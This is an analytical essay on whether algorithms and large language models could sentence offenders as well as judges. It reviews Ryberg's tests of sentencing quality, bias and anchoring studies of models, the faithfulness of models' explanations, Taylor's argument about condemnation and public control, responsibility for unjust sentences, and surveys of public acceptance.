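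Anyone who tests a program by comparing its sentences with judges' sentences has to decide how closely they must match. If the standard is to agree with a judge as often as another judge would, which seems fair, a program could meet it without reading the case file. In the Polish examination, two randomly chosen candidates would have picked the same kind of punishment only about 39% of the time, while a program that always answered "suspended prison term" would have agreed with a randomly chosen candidate 54% of the time.

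### Agreement with the best theory

Under Ryberg's second test, the better program is the one whose sentences agree more with our best ethical theory of punishment. He accepts this in principle, since it is close to a truism, but he thinks nobody can apply it. Theorists disagree about which theory is best, and a court that chose one would still rarely get an exact sentence from it. Desert theorists have written much more about the relative severity of sentences than about their absolute severity. If only consequences matter, the choice between six months and seven for Cole may depend on facts nobody has. When a judge gives eight months and a program gives six, no existing theory can settle which is better.

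*Punishment and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in an Oxford handbook, warns that decisions about replacing judges could therefore rest on ethically arbitrary grounds.

Ryberg accepts that we don't need a detailed theory to reject an absurd program, such as one that gives every thief a life sentence. We can take this point further than he does. A court can know that Cole's sentence should not be longer if his name were different, or shorter if he had also tied up the householder, without knowing what the right sentence is. Most theories of punishment agree on many comparisons like these, and testers can check an algorithm against thousands of them by changing one fact at a time.

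A program that passed such checks where judges failed them would be better than judges in at least that respect. But doubling all its prison terms would usually leave the results unchanged, so the checks can't show whether its sentences are too long.

### Preferring the more lenient program

Many theorists think courts punish too severely, even if they can't say exactly how much. Ryberg cites Douglas Husak, who argues that legislatures have made too many acts criminal, so courts punish some people who should not be punished at all. Von Hirsch thinks prison terms should seldom exceed five years, even for the most serious crimes. If every available sentence is too long, a court could prefer the more lenient program.

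Taken literally, this test would favour a program that fined murderers £100. It needs a lower limit on sentences, and setting one would require some of the missing theory. The test is also no use to people who think present sentences are about right.

Ryberg himself objects that one program may give some offenders lighter sentences than another program would, and give others harsher ones. In his example, all three offenders deserve lighter sentences than either program gives them.

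| Offender | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 months | 4 months |
| B | 6 months | 3 months |
| C | 8 months | 9 months |

The first program treats two of the three people more leniently, but the second imposes fewer months in total. To his knowledge, no modern retributivist has explained how to compare such patterns.

Even if we knew what sentence each of the three deserved, we would still have to choose how to count the errors. Suppose each deserved two months. The first program then imposes 11 undeserved months in total and the second imposes 10, so the second looks better. But if we square each person's excess to give large errors more weight, the totals are 53 and 54, and the first looks better.

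Ryberg expects this kind of comparison to be common. Few governments would consider a program that applied von Hirsch's five-year limit, so the programs that courts compare will probably stay close to present practice and differ in small ways.

### The average of the experts

The philosopher Thomas Douglas has proposed a test that can handle mixed patterns. Experts with different views about punishment each give the sentence they think is best for every case in some range. The mean or median of their answers becomes the target for each case, and the better program is the one whose sentences are closer to the targets overall. Douglas offers this as a rule of thumb and doesn't claim that agreement among experts makes a sentence right.

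Testers would have to choose the mean or the median of the experts' recommendations as the target. Suppose three experts recommend 6, 10 and 20 months for Cole. A judge's sentence of 14 months is closer than a program's 9 to the mean of 12, but the program's is closer to the median of 10.

Ryberg likes the idea but makes three objections. The first is that experts also disagree about the kind of punishment, and a prison term and a treatment order have no obvious average. A scale of severity might help, at least with short prison terms.

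He also asks why an average should be closer to the truth. If a consequentialist recommends one year and a retributivist recommends three, both will think a two-year sentence is wrong. As with Thomsen's weighted average of theories, whether the compromise is worthwhile depends on how much worse a large error is than a small one.

His most important objection is that the theories don't yet give experts numbers to report. An expert who gives a number anyway must get it from somewhere else, perhaps from the sentences she is used to seeing. The experts' average would then partly measure current practice, which the test was meant to evaluate. Researchers could check for this by giving the same cases to experts in countries with very different prison terms. If the experts' answers mostly followed local practice, we would learn little from their average about what the theories require.

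### Whether advice needs the same test

In *Artificial Intelligence at Sentencing*, Ryberg argues that algorithms raise the same question when they only advise judges, so these problems can't wait even if courts are more likely to use algorithms as advisers than to let them decide. We would have to compare the sentences judges give with and without advice and, where they differ, know which are better.

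Virginia's experience supports him. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study of over 50,000 convictions for drug offences, fraud and larceny in which judges had seen a risk score. The tool recommended alternatives such as probation for people with low scores. Judges who relied on it gave markedly less jail time, but also appeared to discriminate against Black offenders. Stevenson and Doleac, by contrast, had found no overall fall in imprisonment in Virginia.

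Both studies suggest that the advice changed some people's sentences. Whether those changes were improvements depends partly on how much public safety matters compared with giving offenders the punishment they deserve.

Ryberg's argument has less force against advice that only gives a judge information. If a program reports that most burglars like Cole received between 10 and 18 months, we can check this claim without a theory of punishment. We also have some reason to want judges to know relevant facts, even though they may use them badly.

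The argument also applies to reforms that don't involve algorithms. A new guideline or training course for judges will change some sentences, and without a better theory we often can't tell whether the new sentences are closer to what people deserve. The problem remains if we leave the courts alone, because we also can't show that their present sentences are better than a program's.

The gap mainly undermines the claim that algorithmic advice has improved sentences overall. A court can still have reasons to use the advice, such as saving time or removing a known bias. The court needs stronger evidence before letting a program decide sentences, because then no judge can reject a bad figure before it becomes someone's sentence.

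### When consistency makes things worse

Consistency may not be a merit if the average sentence is wrong, as Ryberg argued about programs that copy judges, though supporters of algorithms often treat it as a merit in itself.

Suppose the just sentence for some crime is 18 months. Judges give 24 months on average, with a standard deviation of 8 months, and an algorithm gives everyone 27. The judges' average squared error is the square of their average excess plus the square of their standard deviation, or 6² + 8² = 100. The algorithm's sentences don't vary, so its squared error is 9² = 81. Some other figures in the table assume the judges' sentences follow a bell curve.

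| | Judges | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 24 months | 27 months |
| Standard deviation | 8 months | 0 |
| Average squared error | 100 | 81 |
| Average size of error | 8.1 months | 9 months |
| Offenders who serve too long | 77% | 100% |

The algorithm does better than the judges on squared error, a standard measure in machine learning. But it gives everyone a sentence nine months too long, and about 65 of every 100 offenders would have got a shorter sentence from a judge. The judges do better if each undeserved month is equally bad.

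Squared error favours the algorithm because it treats each additional month of error as worse than the one before. Ryberg finds this view of over-punishment hard to justify and knows of nobody who has defended it. The view isn't absurd, though, since many people would probably rather see 60 offenders each serve one month too long than one offender serve five years too long.

The algorithm might still be better if equal treatment matters in itself. Ryberg looks at three ways to combine equality with giving people the right sentence:

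- If equality always comes first, a court that has given one petty thief 20 years must give the next one 20 years too.
- If the right sentence always comes first, a tiny improvement in the average would justify a huge increase in disparity.
- If the court weighs one against the other, someone has to say how much each counts, and nobody has worked out how.

The third way seems the most sensible. In the example, it would mean asking whether treating everyone alike is worth an average of three more months in prison. Reasonable people could disagree about that, but few would say yes if the algorithm gave everyone 50 months.

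Disparity can also have bad effects, such as making people lose confidence in the courts. Ryberg thinks this is more likely when people can easily see a pattern, as when judges treat a minority more harshly. If the variation has no obvious pattern, the public may hardly notice it.

Consistent errors are easier to correct once someone has found them. Taking nine months off every sentence would remove this algorithm's error entirely, while taking six months off every judge's sentence would correct the average but leave the spread of eight months. But consistent errors can be harder to find. If everyone gets 27 months, nobody's sentence looks unusual, whereas a 40-month sentence stands out when most people get about 24, and the offender's lawyer can point to the difference on appeal.

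### Language models against 123 judges

Researchers have begun to compare judges with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), an Israeli study that Oren Gazal of the University of Haifa presented that May, compared 123 retired judges with versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude. The judges and the models sentenced the offenders in the same two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The researchers tried prompts with and without worked examples, and prompts that told the model to reason step by step.

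The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges', and all the models deviated less from the judges' average than the judges did. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, and they treat the judges' average as a minimal standard. They argue that a model that beats the judges by this standard is closer to any plausible correct sentence.

This reasoning works for a program that always gives exactly the judges' average. Whatever the just sentence is, the average can't be further from it than the judges' sentences are on average. In the earlier example, a program that always gave 24 months would be off by six months, compared with 8.1 months for the judges.

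But a program can be close to the judges' average without being better than the judges. The algorithm that always gives 27 months is only three months from their average, while the judges are typically more than six months from it. The algorithm would pass the Israeli test, yet its average error is larger than theirs. On these figures, its average error would be smaller only if the just sentence were above about 20 months. Anyone who thinks courts over-punish therefore needs to know whether a model's sentences fall above or below the judges' average.

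Two cases are also very few, and the retired judges may have varied more than they would in court because they had little at stake in sentencing a fictional offender. Putting the same question repeatedly to one model is a little like asking one judge repeatedly, so we should expect its answers to vary less than those of 123 different people.

The Ukrainian legal news site SUD.UA, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reports that the researchers see the models as an aid to judges, not a replacement, because a model cannot consider every individual circumstance as a judge can.

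### How close models come to real sentences

Fictional cases let researchers compare many judges, but they don't show whether a model can match the sentences courts actually give. *Comparing AI and Human judges*, a pilot study whose data Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph posted in October 2024, found a strong correlation between models' sentences and real ones. The models were also consistent from one run to the next and with one another.

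A correlation shows that the models tended to give longer sentences where courts did, but the models could still have given the wrong number of months. A program that doubled every real sentence would correlate perfectly with the courts.

In a much larger test, *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) asked 16 models to sentence defendants in cases drawn from 1,100 Chinese judgments. The models' sentences differed from the real ones by about 65 months on average, or more than five years.

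The average percentage error was 219%. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so some of the models' sentences must have been several times too long. Most of these models were small or medium-sized and did not reason at length before answering, so the figures are a poor guide to what the best models can do in 2026.

### Changing facts that should not matter

Hu and colleagues also ran a check that doesn't require knowing the correct sentence. They made 177,100 versions of the case descriptions by changing one fact at a time, such as the defendant's sex, the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out some crimes where a changed fact might matter legally. With the models' randomness set to its minimum, these changes altered the sentence in over 15% of cases on average.

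Of the 15 models tested at this setting, 14 showed more systematic biases than chance would explain, though not all of the changes followed a pattern. Where the defendant's sex made a difference, the models were generally more lenient to women. They tended to be harsher to people registered as living in the countryside. Research on human courts had found both patterns.

Models that predicted real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased. This fits Ryberg's objection to using agreement with judges as a test, because a model that learns to match judges may also learn their biases. Less consistent models showed fewer significant biases, but Hu and colleagues suspect that randomness in the models' predictions hid their biases. A consistent model may therefore be easier to check for bias.

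Another experiment repeated a famous test of human judges. In 2006, Birte Englich and colleagues had legal professionals roll two dice before sentencing a shoplifter. Those who rolled a total of 3 gave an average sentence of 5.28 months, while those who rolled a 9 gave 7.81 months.

In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tried this on Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives each a probability instead of writing text. They told it the total of two dice and asked it to place a shoplifter's sentence on a scale from 3 to 9 months, collecting 500 responses for each total.

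| | Dice total of 3 | Dice total of 9 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal professionals | 5.28 months | 7.81 months | 2.53 months |
| Jev | 6.25 months | 6.55 months | 0.30 months |

The dice changed Jev's sentence by about nine days, compared with two and a half months for the professionals. Jev's sentences differed by about two weeks between dice totals of 2 and 12. No theory of punishment justifies letting dice affect a sentence, so Jev failed this check, though it did better than the professionals.

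However, the comparison probably makes Jev look better than it is. Its sentence was an average of the points on the scale, weighted by the probability it gave to each. Jev spread the probability very widely, which keeps the average near the middle of the scale whatever the dice show.

Jev's other results suggest that famous tests can make a model look more reliable than it is. Imperatrice and colleagues asked Jev whether someone was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. The second can't be more likely, because it includes the first. Jev's answers were perfectly consistent within each version of the question, but they were right all 500 times on a well-known version and wrong all 500 times on an adapted one.

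The order of the options could also matter. In another task, Jev chose between a plan that removed one risk completely and a plan that prevented more harm overall. It chose the plan that prevented more harm 99.6% of the time when that plan was listed second, and 65.6% of the time when it was listed first. A court that used such a model would need to check whether the order of the options on its form affected Cole's sentence.

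A model's response to a defendant's job is harder to interpret. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a small study by a high-school student, described someone who stole from patients and changed only whether the thief was a doctor or a receptionist. Liu collected ten usable answers per version from most models, but none from Claude Sonnet 4.

| | Receptionist | Doctor |
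|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 3.05 years | 3.21 years |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 3.40 years | 3.35 years |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.08 years | 3.14 years |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.94 years | 3.67 years |

In earlier research, people gave the defendant with the more prestigious job a sentence about eight months longer. DeepSeek's gap was larger. The other models showed small differences in both directions, which could easily be chance with so few answers. Liu treats a longer sentence for the doctor as bias, but some judges would see the doctor's theft as a worse betrayal because patients entrust more to a doctor than to a receptionist. The thief's job, unlike a roll of the dice, may be a good reason for a different sentence, so this check depends on a view about what makes a crime serious.

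Models that decide guilt can also be both consistent and biased. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, Sun, Zappala and colleagues repeated a mock-jury experiment using GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models varied less than human jurors in sexual assault cases and were less likely to convict, but they showed the same psychological biases.

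### Following rules and responding to people

A model could ignore irrelevant facts and still handle the relevant ones badly. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

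Tech.co's *Study* reports that GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases, whereas the defendant's character often swayed the federal judges. Sympathy did not strongly affect GPT-4o's decisions.

For an appeal about a point of law, this probably counts in GPT-4o's favour. But when sentencing, judges are required by law to consider many things about the offender, including remorse. A program that treated Cole's apology as an attempt to win sympathy would leave out something a court should count. We would need a separate test to find out whether GPT-4o can tell the difference.

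Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, studied this tension between rules and circumstances in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with members of the public and legal professionals, including judges. The models followed rules more rigidly than the people did, and their decisions varied less. This helps when a rule suits the case, but a rigid program will also apply a bad rule to everyone.

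In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran write that courts should use AI to support human judgement, not to replicate it entirely. They don't conclude that models that follow the law more strictly should replace judges.

Most of the models in these experiments are out of date. GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 came out in 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Jev, whose test ended on 5 October 2026, is the only current system.

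Newer models may make smaller errors, but they aren't necessarily fairer. Hu and colleagues found that neither newer nor larger models were less biased, though they tested none of the leading models of 2026. A court would have to repeat such tests whenever its supplier changed the model, because the new model could give Cole a different sentence even if the law and the facts of his case stayed the same.

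## Whether a machine may punish: reasons, blame and responsibility

Suppose a program's sentences are as good as a judge's. It gives Cole 14 months, for example, as a good judge would have. Many people would still object to letting it decide, because they care about how a court reaches a sentence and who takes responsibility for it, as well as how long the sentence is.

### The reasons Cole is owed

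The abstract of De Oliveira's article, on Legal Theory Blog, contains one such objection. He argues that giving reasons is part of what makes a court's decision binding. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A court has authority over someone only if it can justify its decision in his particular case, and he can contest that justification.
2. A human judge must have written the justification and be able to defend it.
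3. A statistical program's output reflects correlations across many cases, which are not reasons about his case, however accurate the program is overall.
4. So a court that lets such a program decide a sentence has no authority to impose it.

People debating transparency often fail to distinguish between access to a program, understanding of how it works, and justification of what it does. Suppose the court used the simple formula that started at 10 months and added 4 for a tool. Cole has access if the court publishes the formula. He understands it if he can work out that stealing £1,000 less would have shortened his sentence by a month. But he may still want to know why carrying a crowbar adds four months, and the only answer is that this figure best reproduces the sentences of earlier burglars, which explains the figure but doesn't justify it.

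Access is the easiest of these to provide, though courts haven't always required it. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, challenged the use of his COMPAS score, and the Prindle Institute (2021) reports that the courts upheld the vendor's right to keep the calculation secret. Thomsen sees no reason for a sentencing program to be secret. He expects publication to be a condition of using one, as governments publish sentencing guidelines.

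Understanding a program is harder, and Thomsen's test for it is whether a person can reliably predict the output from any input. Leiden Law Blog's *Would you rather be sentenced by a human or a machine* points out that simple if/then rules pass such a test easily, while more elaborate code makes it hard to see what matters. Thomsen replies that any complexity would come from our theory of just sentencing, so a judge who applied the same theory would be equally hard to follow.

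That reply works for the hand-written programs Thomsen favours, but not for a neural network trained on past sentences, because its many weights don't come from anyone's theory. A court could choose a simpler program, perhaps with little loss of accuracy. Ryberg and Petersen, in *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency*, discuss the common assumption that more transparency means less accuracy. For risk scores, at least, the assumption is doubtful, since a formula using only two facts predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

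Judges aren't transparent either. Thomsen notes that nobody can observe how a judge reaches a decision, and that people often give inaccurate reasons for their own decisions. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, as reported by Young (2022), suggest that people demand more explanation from algorithms because they wrongly think they understand how humans decide. If we compare programs with existing courts, as Chiao recommends, a program only has to be as easy to understand as a judge.

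But Cole could understand a decision completely without being given a good reason for it. Ryberg's *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* (2022) argues that valuing the reasons judges give does not commit anyone to a particular view about algorithmic transparency. The judge who sentenced Steven Nunan gave reasons without describing what went on in their brain, and the appeal court could still check the claim about the hammer against the doorbell footage.

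Dancy (2023) argues in *Transparency* that to justify using an algorithm on people, we always need to know how accurate it is and how it distributes the risk of error. Cole could learn both without understanding any of the program's weights. This would help him argue that the court should not be using the program, but he still wouldn't know why he got 14 months.

De Oliveira's third premise seems right about programs that only learn correlations, but many programs apply written rules. Bagaric and Wolf's program could show Cole the starting penalty for burglary and how much his guilty plea reduced it. Those are reasons about his case, and he could contest them by showing that a rule doesn't apply to him.

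The objection to such a program has to rest on the second premise, that a judge must write the reasons. The best argument for this premise is that Cole can argue with a judge. If he explains that he had the crowbar with him for a building job, she can accept the fact and also change her mind about how much the crowbar matters. The program can take the corrected fact, but it will still give crowbars the same weight. Cole could also argue with a judge in an appeal where she sentenced him afresh, so De Oliveira's objection is strongest against autonomous sentencing without such an appeal.

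This objection has little force against advisory software if the judge works out her own reasons. De Oliveira himself distinguishes software that supports a decision from software that substitutes for one, and would allow the first. Programs that draft judgments are harder to classify, because a judge may sign, and even be able to defend, three pages of reasons that she didn't write and wouldn't have thought of herself.

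### Explanations from language models

A language model can write reasons as fluently as a judge. It could sentence Cole to 14 months and write a page of reasons citing the crowbar, the jewellery and his record. The page might be a good justification for the sentence but a poor account of how the model arrived at it.

Hu and colleagues found that a model's sentence could change with facts such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. A tester could extend their check by also collecting the model's explanations. Suppose Cole gets 14 months without a broadcast and 16 with one, and both explanations list only the crowbar, the jewellery and his record. The broadcast then added two months to his sentence without appearing in either explanation.

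When the model writes its reasons before the figure, the tester can also delete the passage about the jewellery, or replace it with one about a stolen bicycle, and let the model continue from there. If it still gives 14 months, the passage probably had little effect on the figure. Reasons written after the figure can't have produced it, though they may still describe what did.

Human judges would sometimes fail such tests too. The legal professionals who rolled a 9 before sentencing a shoplifter presumably didn't think the dice were part of their reasons. A model's failures are easier to detect, because a tester can run the same case a thousand times with one fact changed.

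One could reply that a justification doesn't need to describe how anyone reached the decision. On this view, if the crime merits 14 months for the reasons stated, Cole has no reason to care what happened inside the model.

He should care because several sentences are usually defensible, as they were for Nunan. A model could give 15 months to Black burglars and 13 to white ones, with plausible reasons each time, and nobody reading the reasons in a single case would notice. Checking the reasons can catch an indefensible sentence, but detecting bias among defensible ones requires comparing many cases.

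This problem affects advisory algorithms as much as autonomous ones. A persuasive written explanation may influence a judge more than a number alone, and if it leaves out the factors that actually produced the number, she can't correct for them.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that condemnation distinguishes punishment from a mere penalty. A prison sentence condemns a person for what he did, whereas a parking fine carries little stigma. In *Justice by Algorithm*, Isaac Taylor (2023) uses this idea to object to some ways of using sentencing algorithms.

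He imagines two judges. Judge Judy considers everything relevant and decides each sentence herself. Judge Joe consults a program called ProTRACTOR, which is exactly as good at sentencing as Judy, and he always imposes what it recommends. Taylor thinks Joe's courtroom still lacks something valuable:

1. It is valuable for sentencing to express the community's condemnation of a crime, including how serious the crime was.
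2. A judge's sentence expresses condemnation only if it is her own decision, based on her own reasoning and values.
3. Joe's sentences are not his own decisions.
4. So Joe's sentences do not condemn anyone, even if they match Judy's to the day.

The condemnation matters partly because it shows victims, such as the burgled householder, that the community takes their rights seriously. Taylor doesn't claim that this justifies punishment. Someone might think that only deterrence justifies sending Cole to prison, and still welcome the chance to condemn what he did.

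Taylor defends the third premise by distinguishing two kinds of responsibility. People are accountable for something if we can praise or blame them for it. A decision is attributable to someone if it is really theirs, so that it makes sense to ask them to justify it. Joe should be able to justify following the program. But it would make no sense to ask him why Cole got 14 months instead of 12, because he never considered the question. If ProTRACTOR had a hidden racial bias, its sentences wouldn't reflect Joe's values unless he was biased too.

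One objection to the first premise is that other parts of the process already condemn Cole. The conviction establishes that he committed a crime, and the prison term is a harsh public response to it. Taylor could answer that a conviction doesn't express how bad the crime was. He quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that punishment is a way of telling the criminal "this is how wrong what you did was". But 14 months in prison may convey that no matter who or what set the term. Taylor would need to show that the judge's own deliberation adds something for the householder or for Cole, and he gives no evidence that it does.

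The second premise also seems too strict. With one more burglary conviction, Cole would have faced a minimum sentence, and a judge who thought it too long would usually have had to impose it anyway. The sentence wouldn't have reflected the judge's values, but it would be odd to say that Cole had escaped condemnation. Joe also needn't be indifferent to the crime. He may have listened to the householder, been appalled, and told Cole so before reading out ProTRACTOR's number.

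I think these replies show only that the judge does not have to choose the number herself. Parliament chose the minimum sentence, and Parliament can speak for the community. Taylor reaches a similar view about programs.

### Meaningful public control

Taylor borrows the idea of "meaningful human control" from the debate about autonomous weapons. Many people in that debate call for it because a commander who can veto a weapon's choice of target has little real control if he lacks the time, knowledge or confidence to use the veto. Designers and regulators might exercise meaningful control as well as commanders.

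Taylor first considers requiring judges to have meaningful control over every sentence. He worries that this would be hard to achieve, because judges may not understand a complex program or may trust it too much, and a company may keep it secret. Requiring only that some human have control would be too weak, because if a company's programmers decided how bad burglary is, the result would express the company's opinion and not the community's.

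Taylor settles on meaningful public control, which requires "public agents" to control sentencing decisions. A public agent acts on behalf of the political community and in line with its values or preferences. Judges and members of an agency that designs a program can both be public agents. Even a private company could qualify if officials specified the program tightly enough, though Taylor admits that the government might then as well build it itself.

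The table applies his condition to several arrangements.

| How the court sets Cole's sentence | Does a public agent control it? |
|---|---|
| A judge weighs a program's advice and decides | Yes |
| A program applies rules that a legislature wrote | Yes |
| A program applies patterns that a public agency trained it to find | Only if the agency understands them well enough |
| A judge always follows a company's secret program | Probably not |

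A program can meet the condition with no judge involved, and giving it an officially advisory role doesn't guarantee that it will.

Programs that learn are the difficult case, because no programmer writes the rule that sets the sentence. If a legislature sees such a program's test results and votes to use it, it has chosen a method of sentencing, much as it might choose a method of appointing judges. But no legislator has judged that bringing a crowbar deserves an extra four months, so it is hard to see those months as the community's condemnation of bringing one. Taylor suggests that techniques for explaining learned programs might solve this, but they would help only if a public agent used them to discover the extra four months and could change them.

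The objection counts against advisory algorithms only to the extent that judges behave like Joe. Taylor thinks many might, because people tend to trust automated advice too much. But Virginia's judges departed from the risk scores for young defendants, and the Wisconsin judge's decisions hardly changed when she saw the scores. *Algorithmic sentencing*, a chapter about research on how people work with automated systems, finds that this research doesn't apply straightforwardly to judges, whose incentives, aims and ideologies differ from those of people in other fields.

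Taylor also considers the philosopher Tommie Shelby's argument that a state complicit in the crimes it punishes may lack the standing to condemn them. If Cole's government had helped to create the conditions that led him to burgle houses, its judges might be hypocritical to condemn him. Taylor replies that public control would still be valuable, because the hypocrisy is easier to see when officials decide than when a company's program does.

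### The case nobody foresaw

Another objection is that only a person can respond to Cole as an individual. The Prindle Institute quotes Hillman's view that sentencing, done correctly, is "more art than science". We can put the objection more precisely:

1. A court should take account of anything about a person's case that bears on his sentence.
2. A program takes account only of what its designers or its training data prepared it for.
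3. Some cases contain relevant facts that neither prepared it for.
4. So a program will sometimes ignore a fact that a court should consider.

A program could match judges' overall record and still do much worse than them in strange cases, if it did better in ordinary ones. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* uses "conscience" to mean the ability to see that a mechanically correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way to avoid it.

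Thomsen answers that designers don't need a complete list of mitigating circumstances, because a judge can tell the program whether there are any. The judge could enter "yes" for the burglar who called an ambulance for the householder, even though nobody had foreseen his case.

The program would still have to determine how much this should reduce his sentence. If every "yes" takes off the same percentage, he gets the same reduction as a burglar with a much weaker excuse. If the judge enters the percentage, he gets the reduction he deserves, but the judge has then decided an important part of his sentence. Thomsen's answer leaves unforeseen facts to a person, so it supports a mostly autonomous system better than a completely autonomous one.

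In *Sentencing by Computer*, Bagaric and Wolf acknowledge that it may be difficult to put judges' nuanced knowledge into a program. But they think sentencing needs less human judgement than a trial, because the facts are already settled and nobody has to decide whom to believe. That is too optimistic, because someone may still have to decide whether Cole's apology is sincere, or whether he really intends to stop using heroin.

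Language models weaken the second premise. They read ordinary prose, so the ambulance could affect the sentence even if nobody had listed it as a factor. But a model may not respond well to something so unusual, since models have been found to follow rules more rigidly than people do. People can also miss what is special about a case, especially after a long run of burglary cases.

Mercy is a further difficulty for algorithmic sentencing, and Dagan and Baron's *The Compassionate Computer* makes a preliminary attempt to integrate it. The paper distinguishes "justice" mercy from "pure" mercy. On a natural reading, a court shows justice mercy when the usual sentence would be unfair to the particular person, and pure mercy when the usual sentence would be fair but the court reduces it out of compassion.

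Justice mercy means responding to the right facts. A program can have a rule for that, as Bagaric and Wolf's does for people on whom prison would be unusually hard. Pure mercy is harder to put into a rule. Suppose Cole's mother is dying, and a judge shortens his term so that he can see her, although he has no right to a shorter one. If a program shortened the term of everyone whose parent is dying, Cole could demand the reduction, and the court would only be giving him what the rules required. A program could avoid this by granting reductions at random, but then it wouldn't be granting them out of compassion.

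Some people won't regret losing pure mercy from the courtroom. If one judge pities Cole and another doesn't pity an identical burglar, the second man serves longer for no reason that he could accept. People who value pure mercy could leave it to somebody else, such as a judge who can only shorten the program's sentences, or a minister who grants pardons. The objection hardly applies to advisory systems, because the judge is still free to be merciful. It would apply more if the system made leniency harder, for instance by requiring written reasons every time she goes below the recommended sentence.

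### Who answers for an unjust sentence

Now suppose that the program, for all its good results, gives Cole 41 months because of a pattern it learned from badly scanned case files. Who is responsible? The worry is that nobody is:

1. When a court punishes someone unjustly, a person should answer for it.
2. People answer only for what they chose, or could have foreseen and prevented.
3. Nobody chose Cole's 41 months, and nobody could have foreseen them.
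4. So nobody answers for them, and a court should not use a system that can produce such a result.

Joe seems the obvious person to blame, since he read out the sentence. Taylor accepts that we could blame Joe if he knew the program was unreliable. But if the program was as good as a competent judge, Taylor is inclined to think Joe isn't responsible for the unjust sentences it occasionally recommends, though Taylor admits that people's intuitions differ. The programmers didn't write the pattern into the program, and the officials who bought it had seen good test results.

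The third premise is weaker than it looks. The officials could foresee that some people would be sentenced unjustly, even though nobody could foresee that Cole would be one of them. If the tests showed a serious error in 1% of cases, and the court passes 10,000 sentences a year, the officials knew to expect about 100 unjust sentences a year. Accepting that number may have been reasonable if judges would have made more mistakes, but the officials chose to accept it and can be asked to defend their choice.

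"Answering" for a sentence can also mean several things. Cole needs someone to explain what went wrong, someone to shorten the sentence, and someone to compensate him if he has already served too long. The law can assign each of these duties in advance without finding anyone to blame. Taylor discusses the philosopher David Miller's idea of outcome responsibility, which says that a group may have to bear the consequences of a decision that wasn't really its own. On this view, the public could owe Cole compensation.

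Existing courts often do without blame too. The appeal judges shortened one of Nunan's sentences without punishing the trial judge for the mistake. Still, the possibility of criticism gives a judge a reason to be careful, and she may remember the mistake when she sentences the next burglar. A program may repeat its mistakes unless somebody maintains it, so a court that used one would need to make a named person responsible for finding and fixing errors.

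Advisory use may hide the problem rather than solve it. The judge signs the sentence and is responsible for it, but if she has four minutes for each case and can't see how the program works, she is in much the same position as the commander with a useless veto. When the 41 months turn out to be a mistake, everyone can blame her, although she had no realistic chance of catching it.

### What the public accepts

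The last objection is that sentencing by machine could make people less willing to obey the law, even if every sentence were right. People obey the law partly because they think legal procedures are fair, and they may regard machine-made sentences as unfair.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested the middle step of this argument on 1,710 Americans, sampled to match the national population. Each person read about a man who lost a case. In one version, an arbitrator or an algorithm refused him a refund for a camera. In another, a judge or an algorithm refused him bail. In the third, he received the maximum 15 years for manslaughter after he waved a gun at a bank teller during a robbery and she died of a heart attack. The descriptions presented the human and the algorithm as equally competent.

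People then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the procedure was fair. The averages in the table come from the study's regression results.

| | Human decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
| Camera refund | 3.59 | 3.24 |
| Bail | 4.63 | 4.22 |
| Sentencing | 4.97 | 4.42 |

Overall, people rated the algorithm 0.47 points lower. The gap looks widest for sentencing, but the differences between the three gaps could easily be due to chance. Even the algorithm that sentenced John scored above the scale's midpoint of 4.

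Some of the descriptions gave John a hearing, and some said that anyone could follow how each factor had affected the decision. Each feature raised the rating by about 0.3 points. In a second experiment with 5,086 people, which used only the bail case, the algorithm scored 0.58 points lower than the human. A hearing added 0.29 points and an understandable decision added 0.30, for both the human and the algorithm.

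An algorithm that offers a hearing and a clear explanation would therefore seem about as fair as a judge who offers neither. This is encouraging for courts that now decide without them. It doesn't show that an algorithm can match a judge who offers both, since they improve her rating too.

In the algorithm's hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. Chen and colleagues also found that the gap seemed to depend more on doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than on whether John had a voice or the decision-maker understood him. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests many people's discomfort could fade if programs proved accurate. If so, the public may care less than Taylor does about who makes the decision.

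Other evidence is less favourable to algorithms. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 Pew Research Center survey in which 56% of Americans found it unacceptable to use risk scores for people up for parole, and 42% found it acceptable. The same review cites a 2024 study by Kim and Peng that found a general preference for human judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did. This may be because people who expect unfair treatment from a human judge have less to lose with an AI judge.

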